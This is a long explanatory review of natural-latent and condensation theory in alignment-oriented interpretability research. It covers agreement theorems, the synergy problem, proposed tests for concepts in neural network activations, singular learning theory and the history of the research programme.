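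If such a division exists, it is unique. Two drinks that share information must be in the same group, since the groups are independent, and two drinks that share none must be in different groups, since the drinks in each group share a recipe. If we draw a line between every two drinks that share information, the groups are the connected clusters. The customer and the bartender therefore find the same clusters, and by the theorem their recipes for each cluster are equivalent, so when she points at drink 7, he knows which recipe to use.

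The model assumes that both agents have already divided the scene into the same eight drinks and observed all of them. Wentworth and Lorell call this their most egregious simplification. The groups would also hardly ever be independent in practice, because all drinks are liquids in containers. The computer therefore has access to a database of everything both agents already know, so only the remaining information has to divide neatly. Wentworth and Lorell give this as the main reason to expect such simple structures in a complicated world, but a reviewer of the post thought the claim needed more support. The two agents must also agree on what the database contains. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of this background knowledge too, which would let the agents coordinate on it in the same way.

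Intermediate cases cause problems even with a shared database. A shandy, which is beer mixed with lemonade, shares information with both beers and lemonades, so it joins the two clusters into one. No single recipe is natural over the combined cluster, and the division both agents were looking for no longer exists. The same problem arises if two of four pints come from one brewery and share details that the other two lack. A group has a natural latent only if anything shared by some of its members is shared by all of them. Wentworth and Lorell allow for small errors in the recipes, but they don't analyse how these errors affect the uniqueness of the groups.

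The reviewer also wanted a rigorous example of a natural latent of this kind and suggested using a long program as the recipe and running it on long random strings. With high probability, the recipe should then be a natural latent over the outputs. This would show that the conditions are consistent, but not that drinks, dogs or anything else people name meets them. The reviewer thought that real categories depend partly on values, since an agent benefits from distinguishing the features that affect its decisions. A customer who avoids alcohol has good reason to sort drinks by alcohol content, however similar they otherwise are, and the model doesn't account for that reason.

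### Splitting a circuit into parts

An engineer's summary of an electronic circuit might list the voltage on every wire. Many other summaries contain exactly the same information. For two wires with voltages V1 and V2, for example, the sum V1 + V2 and the difference V1 − V2 together determine both voltages. Because a natural latent is unique only up to a relabelling of its values, the theory so far gives no reason to prefer the engineer's list.

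*The Plan − 2025 Update* briefly proposes choosing components of the summary that are natural over different physical chunks of the circuit, but it doesn't give a worked example. If each wire is equally likely to be at any of eight voltages, independently of the other, the full summary contains 6 bits. A piece of the first wire reveals only 3 of them, so the summary isn't redundant over the pieces of both wires. V1 alone is redundant over the pieces of the first wire, since the voltage is practically the same all along it. The sum isn't, because a piece of the first wire leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about V2. Choosing components this way therefore separates the summary into the voltages that the engineer uses.

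A transistor needs more latents than a wire does. It has a shape that persists over time, as a chair does, and it shares a voltage with each wire attached to it. Its design is a latent over many transistors of the same model, just as the general properties of dogs are a latent over many dogs. Wentworth claims only that the conditions can pick out the components "to some extent". Even a complete set of these latents would leave out what a transistor is for, which is to let one voltage control a current.

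### When no single part reveals the whole

Thane Ruthenis, who also works on natural abstraction, asked how the theory could handle information that is in a whole but in none of its parts. An atom in a dog could equally well be part of a cat or an elephant. The label "dog" is synergistic over the atoms, meaning that many atoms together determine it but a single atom gives practically no information about it. Redundancy therefore fails completely if the observables are single atoms. Larger pieces help with dogs, since a fragment of DNA is enough to identify the species, but they don't necessarily help in general. Ruthenis's other example is a precisely engineered nanomachine, where the position of one appendage might be consistent with either extracting resources or travelling fast.

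Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he and Lorell were working on it. He wanted a condition between strong redundancy, which is too strict because nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, and the weak form, which is too loose because an observer can lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. If most random subsets containing about 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog, then perhaps the atoms must be nearly independent given the latent, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

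He also explained why the simplest version of this idea is false. The counterexample uses XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It has three variables and a secret bit. For each pair of variables, one stores the result of a new coin toss, and the other stores the XOR of that result and the secret. Each variable then holds two random-looking bits that reveal nothing about the secret, but any two variables reveal it completely. The variables are still dependent given the secret. Someone who knows it can work out one stored bit in each pair from the other, so the dependence among the three variables rises from 2 bits to 3.

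The same trick works if 1,000 variables hide a secret that any 20 of them (2%) can reveal. Each variable then has to store a bit for every group of 20 it belongs to, or about 7 × 10³⁹ bits. Wentworth suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of the variables might rule out such cases, so that the idea would still hold. Cryptographers can hide a secret this way with only 10 bits per variable, by making each variable a point on a random curve. But any 20 points then reveal the entire curve, which accounts for all the dependence between the variables. The curve therefore meets Wentworth's condition, even though the secret alone doesn't. This example is consistent with his suggestion, but he hasn't published a proof.

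Ruthenis had considered the same condition and proposed adding a hierarchy. Molecules would be abstractions over atoms, larger structures over molecules, and so on up to the dog. Each level would supply the sizes and spatial arrangement that the next needs, so an analyst would have to go through the levels in order. He acknowledged that this doesn't quite work either. He also considered using video, since every frame of a film of a dog shows a dog, which restores redundancy over time. He thought this was too weak a requirement, because many concepts seem to describe how parts work together at a single moment.

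The objection is less damaging to translation than it may seem. If 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, a random half is more than enough. If the observables are two random halves, the label is a redund, so any Bob whose latents mediate between the halves must be able to compute it. But either half also reveals the animal's posture, size and organ positions. A natural latent over the halves would have to include all of this as well as the label, and somebody would still have to separate the label from the rest.

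### Is the definition circular?

In Wentworth and Lorell's account, the general properties of dogs come from large sets of dogs, but collecting such a set seems to require already knowing what a dog is.

Wentworth and Lorell raise this worry themselves. They answer that ordinary clustering algorithms face the same problem and solve it iteratively. The algorithm starts with a guess about each cluster's properties. It assigns every animal to the cluster that fits it best, recalculates each cluster's properties from its animals, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, but usually to only a few, and most of the clusters match from one run to the next.

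One reader of the post thought this only moved the problem to choosing the features. A clustering algorithm needs a list of features, and people know to look at fur, barks and genomes because they already understand dogs.

Wentworth replied with a pair of equations, x = f(y) and y = g(x), where x is the membership of the clusters and y is their properties. A circular definition is a problem only if the two equations are equivalent. For example, x = y/2 + 1 and y = 2x − 2 are the same equation, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy it. If the second equation is y = x/2 + 1 instead, each variable still depends on the other, but the only solution is x = y = 2.

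The equations resolve the charge of circularity, but Wentworth treats the choice of features as a separate problem. He expects most large and varied lists of features to yield the same cluster of dogs, and he proposes to look specifically for clusters that are stable in this way. Whether clusters depend on the choice of features is an empirical question, and the answer differs between concepts. For example, dogs can be grouped by either genome or appearance, but trees can't be grouped by genome.

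The reader who asked about features would have preferred to define abstractions by their usefulness. A gear's rigidity makes it useful as well as predictable, because pressing on one tooth turns the whole gear. The sound of the word "stop" is useful because other people react to it, and a list of what recordings of the word have in common would leave this out.

### One dog and dogs in general

A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* had felt since the earlier posts that Wentworth and Lorell were grouping together things that differ in important ways. The reader later found the distinction in introductory formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language. In a standard treatment, the name "Fido" refers to an individual, while "dog" stands for a function that takes any individual and returns true or false. The sentence "Fido is a dog" applies that function to Fido. The reader thought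 Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when he should have studied particular words in detail and generalised slowly.

The bar model does represent individuals and kinds separately. Drink 7 is a string, its category is a number attached to that string, and the recipe for the category is another string. Wentworth and Lorell use the same pair of naturality conditions for both, applying them to the parts of one thing or to many things of the same kind. Using one tool for both purposes seems fair. The criticism has more force for combining concepts. A small elephant is a large animal, so "small elephant" doesn't just pick out the things that are both small and elephants. Natural latents don't yet have rules for such cases, as formal semantics does.

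Another commenter doubted that a definitive theory of concepts is possible, and compared the search for one to a search for the formula for a strong economy. The commenter guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, later said it might be nearer 1,000, and admitted to offering few arguments for this. The warning about the size of the subject is reasonable, though Wentworth and Lorell's theorem addresses the narrower problem of when two agents can translate a latent.

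### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has the same aim as natural latents but describes a whole system of latents from the start. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to keep the pile as light as possible for every combination of questions. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations are better kept in their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. If a clerk copied them into both subjects' notebooks, the clerk would carry them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

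In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X1, …, Xn. Demski stresses that they needn't be direct observations, since dividing raw experience into variables already imposes a way of seeing it. Each latent Y_A has a scope A, which is the set of variables that it helps to determine. The latents whose scopes include a variable must together determine it exactly. For a question about a set of variables S, the cost is the conditioned score:

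score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A), summed over every A that overlaps S

The conditioning is there because a clerk who fetches the fluid mechanics notebook always has the differential equations notebook too, so the first can rely on the second. The score is at least H(X_S), the entropy of the answers, and a system that reaches this minimum for every S is a perfect condensation. Ordinary compression minimises only the score for retrieving everything at once, and can produce an unreadable block. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski says condensation adds "local relevance", meaning that someone can answer a typical question from a small part of the stored information.

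Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin toss chooses between animals and tools. Three words then come independently from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic contributes one bit, and so does each choice of word. Kirchner compares three ways to store this information. One stores each word whole. Another stores the topic once with a scope of all three words, and adds one bit for each word. The last gives the topic the wrong scope, words 2 and 3 only, so word 1 needs its own copy. The costs in bits are:

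| Question | Minimum | Words stored whole | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. The others incur penalties exactly where a clerk reads the topic twice, so the penalties also show where the mistake is.

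Gillen and Chiang (2026) use a larger example in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. Their data are 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones works as well as any other for questions about the whole set, but answering a question about the last point alone requires the information behind all 36. A model with separate latents for the common shape, the groups and the clusters does much better on questions about only a few points. It isn't perfect, because a few points can't determine the centre of a cluster exactly.

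Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree, though their individual latents needn't match. For any scope A, the collection of latents in either condensation whose scope is A or contains A determines the corresponding collection in the other. He also proves an approximate version for imperfect scores, in which recovering a latent may require a somewhat larger collection because information can leak into latents with similar scopes.

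### Where condensation and natural latents differ

In Kirchner's example, the theories give the same answer. Any of the three words reveals the topic, and the words are independent given the topic, so the topic is a natural latent over them. The bits that distinguish "cat" from "dog" each belong to only one word, so a natural latent leaves them out, but condensation keeps them as latents with a scope of one.

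The two theories give different results if the example changes slightly. Suppose another coin toss decides whether words 1 and 2 are both in capitals or both in lower case, while word 3 is always in lower case. The three words then have no natural latent in the strong sense. The topic alone leaves one bit of dependence between words 1 and 2, and the topic together with the case of those words fails redundancy because word 3 doesn't reveal their case. A perfect condensation still exists, in which the topic has a scope of all three words, the case has a scope of words 1 and 2, and each word has its private bit.

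Gillen and Chiang prove that the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observable together form a weak natural latent, one that can still be recovered if any one observable is missing. In this example, that latent is the topic plus the capitals, which an observer can read from any two of the words. The same pair is a strong natural latent over words 1 and 2. Gillen and Chiang also prove that a condensation yields a strong natural latent for a set of observables if all the information those observables share is in latents that contribute to every one of them. Conversely, one can build a condensation from any natural latent, with at most twice the error.

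Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's. His result covers systems with many parts, but the match it establishes is weaker. In the example, Alice might store the capitals directly, while Bob stores a bit that is 1 if the words are in capitals and the topic is tools, or if neither is true. Both systems are perfect. Alice can infer nothing about the capitals from Bob's bit alone, but she can infer them exactly from the bit and the topic together. She can translate each of Bob's latents only together with the broader ones above it.

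Factored space models, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describe similar structures. They represent a world as a set of independent factors, and the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Variables whose histories don't overlap are independent. In the example, the latents in Alice's condensation can serve as the factors, and the history of word 1 consists of the topic, the capitals and its private bit. But the definition takes the factors as given, so it can describe a system of latents without explaining why two agents would choose compatible ones. That explanation has to come from the agreement theorem.

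Condensation also has the synergy problem. Every latent in a perfect condensation must be a function of each single observable in its scope, which is the same strong redundancy condition. Demski notes that even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin tosses and X3 is their XOR. Any two of these variables are independent, so they have no latent in common. If each variable has only its own private bit, describing all three takes 3 bits, although they contain only 2 bits of information. If the latents for X1 and X2 also contribute to X3, answering a question about X3 alone takes 2 bits instead of 1.

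Demski also finds the retrieval model somewhat artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerks could keep a separate notebook for each question and would have no reason to share anything. The theory counts the weight of the notebooks but not the computation needed to use them. There is also little evidence from real data. Kirchner has tried the score on small language models but hasn't tested the central claim, that two good solutions agree on their concepts.

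### Latents that need many observables

In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) relaxes the requirement about single observables. In what he calls an almost perfect condensation, a set of observables has to determine a latent only if it includes enough members of the latent's scope. Each observable must also have few enough latents behind it, and the latents must have nearly the same independence structure as in a perfect condensation. If the scopes also differ enough from one another, the latents of any two such systems should pair off one to one, with each nearly determining its partner. Without the condition on scopes, a small group of latents in one system determines each latent in the other.

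His example uses a collection of dice, each with its own random bias. Every observation is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice. No single observation comes close to revealing a die's bias, but a large enough set of observations involving that die does. The biases form an almost perfect condensation, provided that no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations.

This partly meets the condition Wentworth wanted for the dog and its atoms, since it allows a latent that only a reasonably large subset can reveal. It doesn't settle his conjecture, because Eisenstat assumes the independence that Wentworth hoped to derive. Eisenstat says that theorems of this kind can be proved, but his post neither states them exactly nor proves them, and he calls his example artificial. His definition also had no clear connection to the cost of retrieval. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation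 Conditions* (2026) tries to establish one.

Much is left to do, as visual scenes show. One latent might describe the position and overall shape of a tree, and another a branch. If the tree is much larger than the branch, an observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, and the two latents separate cleanly. But a large branch helps determine the tree's shape, so an observer who hasn't seen it doesn't know the shape well, and the conditions for a one-to-one match are not met.

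Eisenstat finds the same difficulty in a random walk, in which a point randomly moves up or down one step at a time. One agent might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway mark and then halfway through each half, while another uses slightly different times. Both summaries are sensible. None of their latents correspond exactly, but a few latents from one summary give a good estimate of any one latent in the other. Much of the world is probably more like the random walk than like a bar with three kinds of drink. If so, researchers who look for human concepts in another mind should expect to reconstruct each concept from several of that mind's latents.

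### What the theory still lacks

*The Plan − 2025 Update* lists four gaps in the study of physical systems, one of which is representation. Natural latents determine what information agents need to share but not how they store it, which was also Chan, Lang and Jenner's concern about encoding. Wentworth wants to know which representations are natural.

He also wants to explain why technical diagrams look so alike. Circuit diagrams and software dependency charts are both string diagrams, which consist of boxes joined by lines. He would like a proof that this format can express any natural high-level description or, if it can't, to know what can. One reader attributed the format to the limits of human attention. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need so many arrows that no one could follow it. On this view, a mind with a larger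 working memory might use descriptions that people could never draw. Another reader thought that string diagrams are the most concise way to show how information passes forward in time and which parts don't influence each other.

The third gap concerns high-level laws. The theory can identify temperature, pressure and density as the variables that matter in a gas, but it doesn't produce the equation that relates them. For a transistor, it might identify the terminal voltages without giving a rule for the current. Wentworth is looking for general facts about such laws, including how to derive them efficiently from the behaviour of the small parts and how to represent them.

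The last problem is going back from a summary to the details. Suppose someone knows the overall direction of a magnet in the Ising model and wants to generate a realistic small patch of it. The tiny magnets in the patch depend on their immediate neighbours, so she first has to generate a realistic border. If 96% of the tiny magnets point up, she could make each one on the border point up with that probability. This would give the right proportion, but the ones that point down would be scattered, whereas in the Ising model they tend to occur in clumps. Wentworth says that he and Lorell don't know how to generate a realistic border.

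## Looking for natural latents inside a neural network

Researchers can try the existing theory on a network before closing these gaps. The translation theorem implies a test, and the easiest case is a network trained on die rolls, because the experimenter knows the die's bias, which the network should have learned.

### From the theorem to a test

Bob's network has read the first hundred numbers, X1, and must now predict the next hundred, X2. Let A be some set of its activations at that moment. A researcher can test in four steps whether A represents the die's bias.

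1. Choose the observables and check that the models agree. She draws sequences from Alice's model and compares the probabilities that Alice and the network assign to them. The average difference between the logarithms is the KL divergence.
2. Find activations that mediate. She runs the network on two different records and copies A from the first run into the second. If the odds for X2 become those of the first run, X1 affects the predictions only through A, so A mediates in Bob's model.
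3. Test redundancy. X1 determines A automatically, because the network computed A from it. The informative half of the test is whether a separate predictor can work out A from X2 alone.
4. Compare A with the human concept. Alice's bias has to be approximately natural over the same two blocks for the theorem to connect it to A.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that Alice can draw a conclusion even if A passes only one of the two tests. If A mediates, it must encode the bias, though it may encode other things too. If A is redundant, the bias must encode A, though A may contain less information than the bias. For example, A might hold only the rate at which the die shows a 1 or a 2. If A passes both tests, it carries approximately the same information as the bias.

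We can calculate exact numbers for the bag of two coins. With ten flips in each block, the coin's identity is an almost perfect natural latent. The table compares four things that A might store after the first block.

| What A stores | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flip in order | 0 | 4.7 | A encodes the coin and much else |
| The number of heads | 0 | 1.8 | A encodes the coin and some noise |
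| Whether at least half were heads | 0.007 | 0.012 | A and the coin are nearly equivalent |
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0 | The coin trivially encodes A |

The surplus in A, beyond what the concept Λ accounts for, is

H(A | Λ) = H(A) − H(Λ) + H(Λ | A)

For the number of heads, this is 2.84 − 1 + 0.003, or about 1.84 bits. These bits reflect luck in the first ten flips and don't help predict the next ten.

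A trained network probably resembles the second row more than the third, because it has to update its estimate after every flip, and that requires the running count, not just which side is ahead. So even in this simple case, the researcher should expect to find the concept mixed with noise from the data.

### Wide layers pass too easily

The network's whole input, X1, is always a mediator, and so is any layer that preserves all of it, including the first layer of a network with random weights. Such a layer therefore passes a mediation test before any training. Passing shows that the bias can be computed from the rolls, which Alice already knew.

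A mediator is informative only if it is narrow, and its width has to be measured in bits, because a single 32-bit activation could in principle store 32 coin flips exactly. Running the same test on an untrained network would be a sensible control, since a result that also appears with random weights isn't evidence of learning.

Where to look also depends on the network's design. A recurrent network carries all its information about earlier inputs in a state of fixed size, so that state is an obvious place to look. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can use stored activations from every earlier position. The activations at the last position therefore need not mediate between earlier and later text, and the full set that does mediate grows with the length of the text.

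### Present but unreadable

A layer can contain a concept in the theorem's sense even if nobody can extract it. Suppose Bob's network encrypts its whole record of a hundred rolls, about 258 bits, as a single block and keeps the key in its later layers. Copying the block from one run into another changes the predictions accordingly, so the block passes the mediation test. By the theorem, the block therefore determines the bias to within a small error.

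If the encryption is good, a researcher who treats these blocks as data will find nothing. Similar records produce blocks that look unrelated, and she will almost never see the same block twice, so she can't build a table of what each one means. H(Λ | A) is still small because entropy doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to recover Λ from A.

The network can use the block, though, so its weights must contain some way to decrypt it, and someone with access to the weights might find and reuse that routine. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce encryption, and milder versions of the problem are more likely. If two activations each hold a random-looking bit, and the coin is heads-biased exactly when the bits differ, no weighted sum of the two will reveal the coin's bias, but a very small network could. The theorem applies to both the encrypted block and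 this easy puzzle, and gives no way to tell them apart.

### Estimating entropies

Redundancy is easier to confirm than to rule out. If a predictor estimates A from X2, its average log loss is an upper bound on H(A | X2), apart from sampling error. A low loss therefore shows that the redundancy error is small, but a high loss may only mean that the predictor was too weak, as it would be for an encrypted block.

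For high-dimensional activations, samples alone can't determine even the rough size of the entropy. A million samples of A will almost certainly all be different whether A takes 2⁶⁰ or 2⁶⁰⁰ equally likely values, so without further assumptions they can't distinguish an entropy of 60 bits from one of 600.

Activations are also approximations to real numbers, so the researcher has to decide how finely to round them. In a layer of 4,096 activations, keeping one more binary digit of each can add 4,096 bits to the entropy, most of which may be noise. Readers therefore need to know how she rounded to interpret an error of, for example, two bits.

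She can avoid much of this by testing only a few directions in activation space. But she then has to choose the directions, which is what Wentworth warned against with his slogan about not getting to choose the ontology. If she chooses them badly, she will learn little about the layer from a failed test.

### Choosing the observables

For a die, two consecutive blocks of rolls are a natural choice of parts. For a concept such as "dog", there are many possible pairs of parts, and each pair may have a different natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Anyone who examines a network has to do the same work.

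Adragna, a reader of the work on natural latents, objects that any dataset contains a massive number of them. In a collection of dogs, all the members share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey dogs with three legs also share something more, and so might every other subset. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. The theorem doesn't resolve this, because it guarantees that a natural latent is unique only for a fixed set of observables. A network with limited capacity would presumably keep the latents that improve its predictions most often, but the theorem doesn't rank them.

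Wentworth prefers networks that generate images, because he is interested in patterns in the physical world and thinks it is easier to get to physical dogs from pixels than from the word "dog". A researcher who starts with text may find only facts about writing. For instance, the natural latent over two halves of an article about dogs would include the article's topic, language and style.

Several interpretability researchers disagreed with Wentworth at the end of 2024. One called images a mess and said text maps far more naturally onto people's existing concepts because humans have already done much of the compression. Wentworth answered that this preprocessing is one of the main things interpretability needs to explain. Another researcher doubted that the subject of the data matters much at this stage, because networks presumably follow similar laws when learning from pixels and words.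 Wentworth has the better case if the aim is to identify a concept's counterpart in the world, but it is harder to see why images should be special for studying how networks store information in general.

Activations also can't reveal concepts that stay the same across inputs. If Bob's network trained on a single die, the bias was the same in every example, so the network could store it in its weights instead of estimating it from X1. The same is true of general facts about dogs, which hold across the whole training set. To test for such a latent, the researcher would have to treat two halves of the training data as the observables and compare networks trained on each half.

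### What researchers have tried

There have been very few attempts to find natural latents in neural networks, and no published experiment appears to measure both conditions on a trained network's activations. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper contains only the coin-flip calculation.

Wentworth's early tests came before the theory of natural latents. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index, he announced the project and posted a method based on linear approximation in April 2021, followed by a progress report in September. In 2022 he reported that he had calculated natural abstractions that were "local", in a certain sense, in a generative image network, and that this had worked quite well. The network was small and built for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He later explained that his bar had been low, since he counted an edit as a success if it moved anything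 in the image in any natural way.

The most serious attempt began in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network. A user would change a natural latent inside the network, and the picture would change in a way that made sense to people. They hoped that these edits would match human concepts better than those of earlier tools, and they wanted users to be able to move one person's head, for example. To save time, they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step.

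The project didn't work very well. Wentworth judged the results to be about as good as those on the handwritten digits, and the goal this time was much more ambitious. He and Lorell came to see the project as a major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it. That is probably partly because the methods were crude. Since every step was a shortcut, a bad edit could have come from a flaw in the theory, the approximation or the code. The failure is therefore weak evidence against natural latents, but the project doesn't support them either.

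They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics. They hoped for a simulator that would automatically find the right summary variables at each scale, but had no notable results by the end of 2024. By then they had started another project with an image generator.

In February 2026, Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and philosophy of physics, published two posts that bear on the hypothesis but report no experiments of her own. *An Ontology of Representations* accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the step from "some latents have this property" to "the important ones generally do". One of her arguments concerns the choice of description. To define entropy for a classical gas, physicists must divide a continuous space of states into cells, and she argues that the physics doesn't dictate how. Researchers who round activations make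 a similar choice. They can repeat the test with several roundings to see whether the answer changes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Stakenborg's second post surveys attempts to rediscover physical laws with machine learning, including two cases about orbits. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network, with the symmetries of space and Newton's second and third laws built in, on thirty years of data about the Sun, planets and major moons. When they fitted a formula to the force it had learned, they recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained general-purpose models, including transformers, on simulated orbits without building in these assumptions. The models predicted the orbits very accurately but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new tasks, and the force law fitted to a transformer's predictions made no physical sense.

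Stakenborg concludes that prediction alone doesn't lead a model towards the structure that produced its data. That conclusion is fair for laws but applies less directly to natural latents. The law of gravitation is the same in every simulated system, so as a latent it has no entropy, and the theorem's guarantee is trivial. A closer test would look for something that varies between orbits but stays fixed along each one, such as a planet's energy, which should be natural over two stretches of its path. The failure on new tasks is more troubling. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply in unfamiliar conditions where their predictions differ, which is where alignment researchers most want a guarantee.

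In a comment on *An Ontology of Representations*, a reader described experiments on a network trained to recognise which items occur near each other in time. When the network could memorise its corpus, it reached 97% accuracy in training, but none of what it learned transferred. With a corpus too large to memorise, its accuracy was only 42.75%, but it sorted novels it had never seen into coherent concepts. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the signal, so the network was using sequence and not just surface statistics. These figures come from one comment, and the experiments involve neither naturality condition, but the results fit the theory's distinction between a Bob who stores X1 whole and one who has to compress it.

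The simplest informative experiment would be to train a small network on rolls of many dice with different biases, then apply the four steps above to both the trained network and an untrained copy. Success would be only weak evidence that the steps work for a concept like "dog", but failure would be easier to interpret than a bad picture of a head.

### The mind-first approach

The four-step test looks for a given human concept in the network, whereas the mind-first approach in *The Plan − 2025 Update* starts from the network itself. Researchers would train networks on images or video of real physical systems, study what information passes between their parts and in what format, and repeat this with different designs and datasets. The aim is to learn how training encodes the environment's structure in a network, without first knowing what that structure is. If researchers understood this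 process well enough, they could identify concepts in a network trained on the real world that nobody had thought to test for.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) suggests what such a law might look like, although it isn't about natural latents. It presents a mathematical theory of when networks learn to represent variables linearly, and tests the theory on small image-recognition networks. The images show simple objects that differ in two binary variables, shape and colour, with 1,000 examples per class. The floor, walls, size and orientation vary at random. Across 20 training runs, the measure of linear structure in the last layer was higher in deeper networks and lower in networks that started with larger weights. In a network with eight layers, the measure rose from layer to layer.

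These patterns concern format and are not specific to shapes or colours, so they are the kind of pattern the mind-first approach needs. They also count against a simple account of convergence, because two networks can learn the same variables from the same images and still store them differently if one began with larger weights.

Wentworth also mentions commutative diagrams, which show that two sequences of steps give the same result. For example, adding a roll to the record and then counting the sixes gives the same answer as counting the sixes first and then updating the total. An internal summary that tracks the world has to satisfy equations like this. Wentworth says these equations have some surprising approximate solutions in neural networks, such as activations that are mostly zero, but he doesn't think this answers the main question of how networks represent the environment.

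### Singular learning theory

Wentworth thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation for the mind-first approach. The theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. It measures how much of the space of possible weights each solution takes up.

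Suppose two weights can each vary between −½ and ½. If the loss, or prediction error, is w₁² + w₂², both weights must be close to zero for the loss to be low. The settings with a loss below a tolerance ε of 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and the good settings form a strip with an area of 0.02, about 64 times as large. As ε shrinks, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so it acts as a count of the weights that a solution constrains, with each weight counting as ½.

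After n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the average loss per example. With 10,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 10 wins even if its predictions are worse by up to about 0.013 bits per example. With a million examples, it can afford to be worse by only about 0.0002 bits. The learner therefore starts with simple solutions and moves to complicated ones when the data justify them.

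Wentworth thinks this is the right way to picture what it means for a network to have learned something. But it doesn't explain how the network represents structure in the environment.

A commenter on the plan objected that even the mental picture is wrong for real networks. A Bayesian learner compares every possible setting of the weights, but ordinary training moves in small steps and uses information only from nearby settings. The commenter estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, local training would need on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c depends on the method, because it could find the solution only by chance. If the solution can be learned in chunks of 50 parts that each improve the predictions, the time depends mainly on e^(50c). With c = 0.1, a chunk takes about 150 steps, while learning the whole solution at once would take about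 10⁴³.

On this view, it matters how easily training can get from one solution to the next, as well as how much room the final solution takes up. The commenter cited the problem of learning whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones. A partial solution that uses all but one of those bits is no more accurate than guessing. The commenter hadn't worked out the argument mathematically or tested it, but a theory of real networks would probably have to account for it.

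Local training may even help natural latents, by favouring redundant latents over those that appear only when many parts of the data come together. Redundant information is the opposite of the odd-or-even problem, since any one part of the data reveals it. A network could start to learn a dog's species from its fur and add the bark and the face later, improving its predictions at each stage. This is a guess, and it needs a theory of the learning path that singular learning theory in its basic form doesn't supply.

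### Belief states in activations

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found a predicted structure in a trained network. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of the sequence would assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle. Every new symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule, and over many symbols the points trace out a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to these beliefs and found the same fractal in the activations.

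A belief state is closely related to a natural latent but not identical to it. For the bag of two coins, the odds that the coin favours heads are 9^(h − t) after h heads and t tails. After ten flips, this belief carries the same information as the number of heads (the second row of the table above). It mediates perfectly between past and future, and the past determines it, but the future leaves 1.8 bits of uncertainty about it. A network that tracks belief states therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption about Bob. To get a natural latent, the researcher still has to isolate the part of the belief that the future would also reveal.

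Shai and colleagues knew the hidden process, so they could calculate the pattern in advance. In the mind-first version, a researcher would start with a network trained on real data, search for sets of activations that repeat at different scales, and use their symmetries to infer how the network updates its beliefs. That might reveal which latents the network uses and what they correspond to in the world. This is much harder without a known pattern to fit.

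Storage is another difficulty. If a network tracks 1,000 independent latents with eight possible values each, storing every probability to 8 bits takes 64,000 bits, while storing only the best guess for each latent takes 3,000. A large network might have room for that. But if the latents depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the full belief needs a probability for each of 8¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A network would have to use whatever independence it could find, or keep only rough summaries such as the most likely value and the spread. In either case the geometry would differ from the ideal observer's.

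### The shift in 2025

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. During 2024, they estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. At the end of that year, Wentworth thought this was plausible, especially if experiments began to give them regular feedback. Two years earlier, he had written that theory was progressing faster than he expected and practice more slowly, which he called a potential warning sign that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality.

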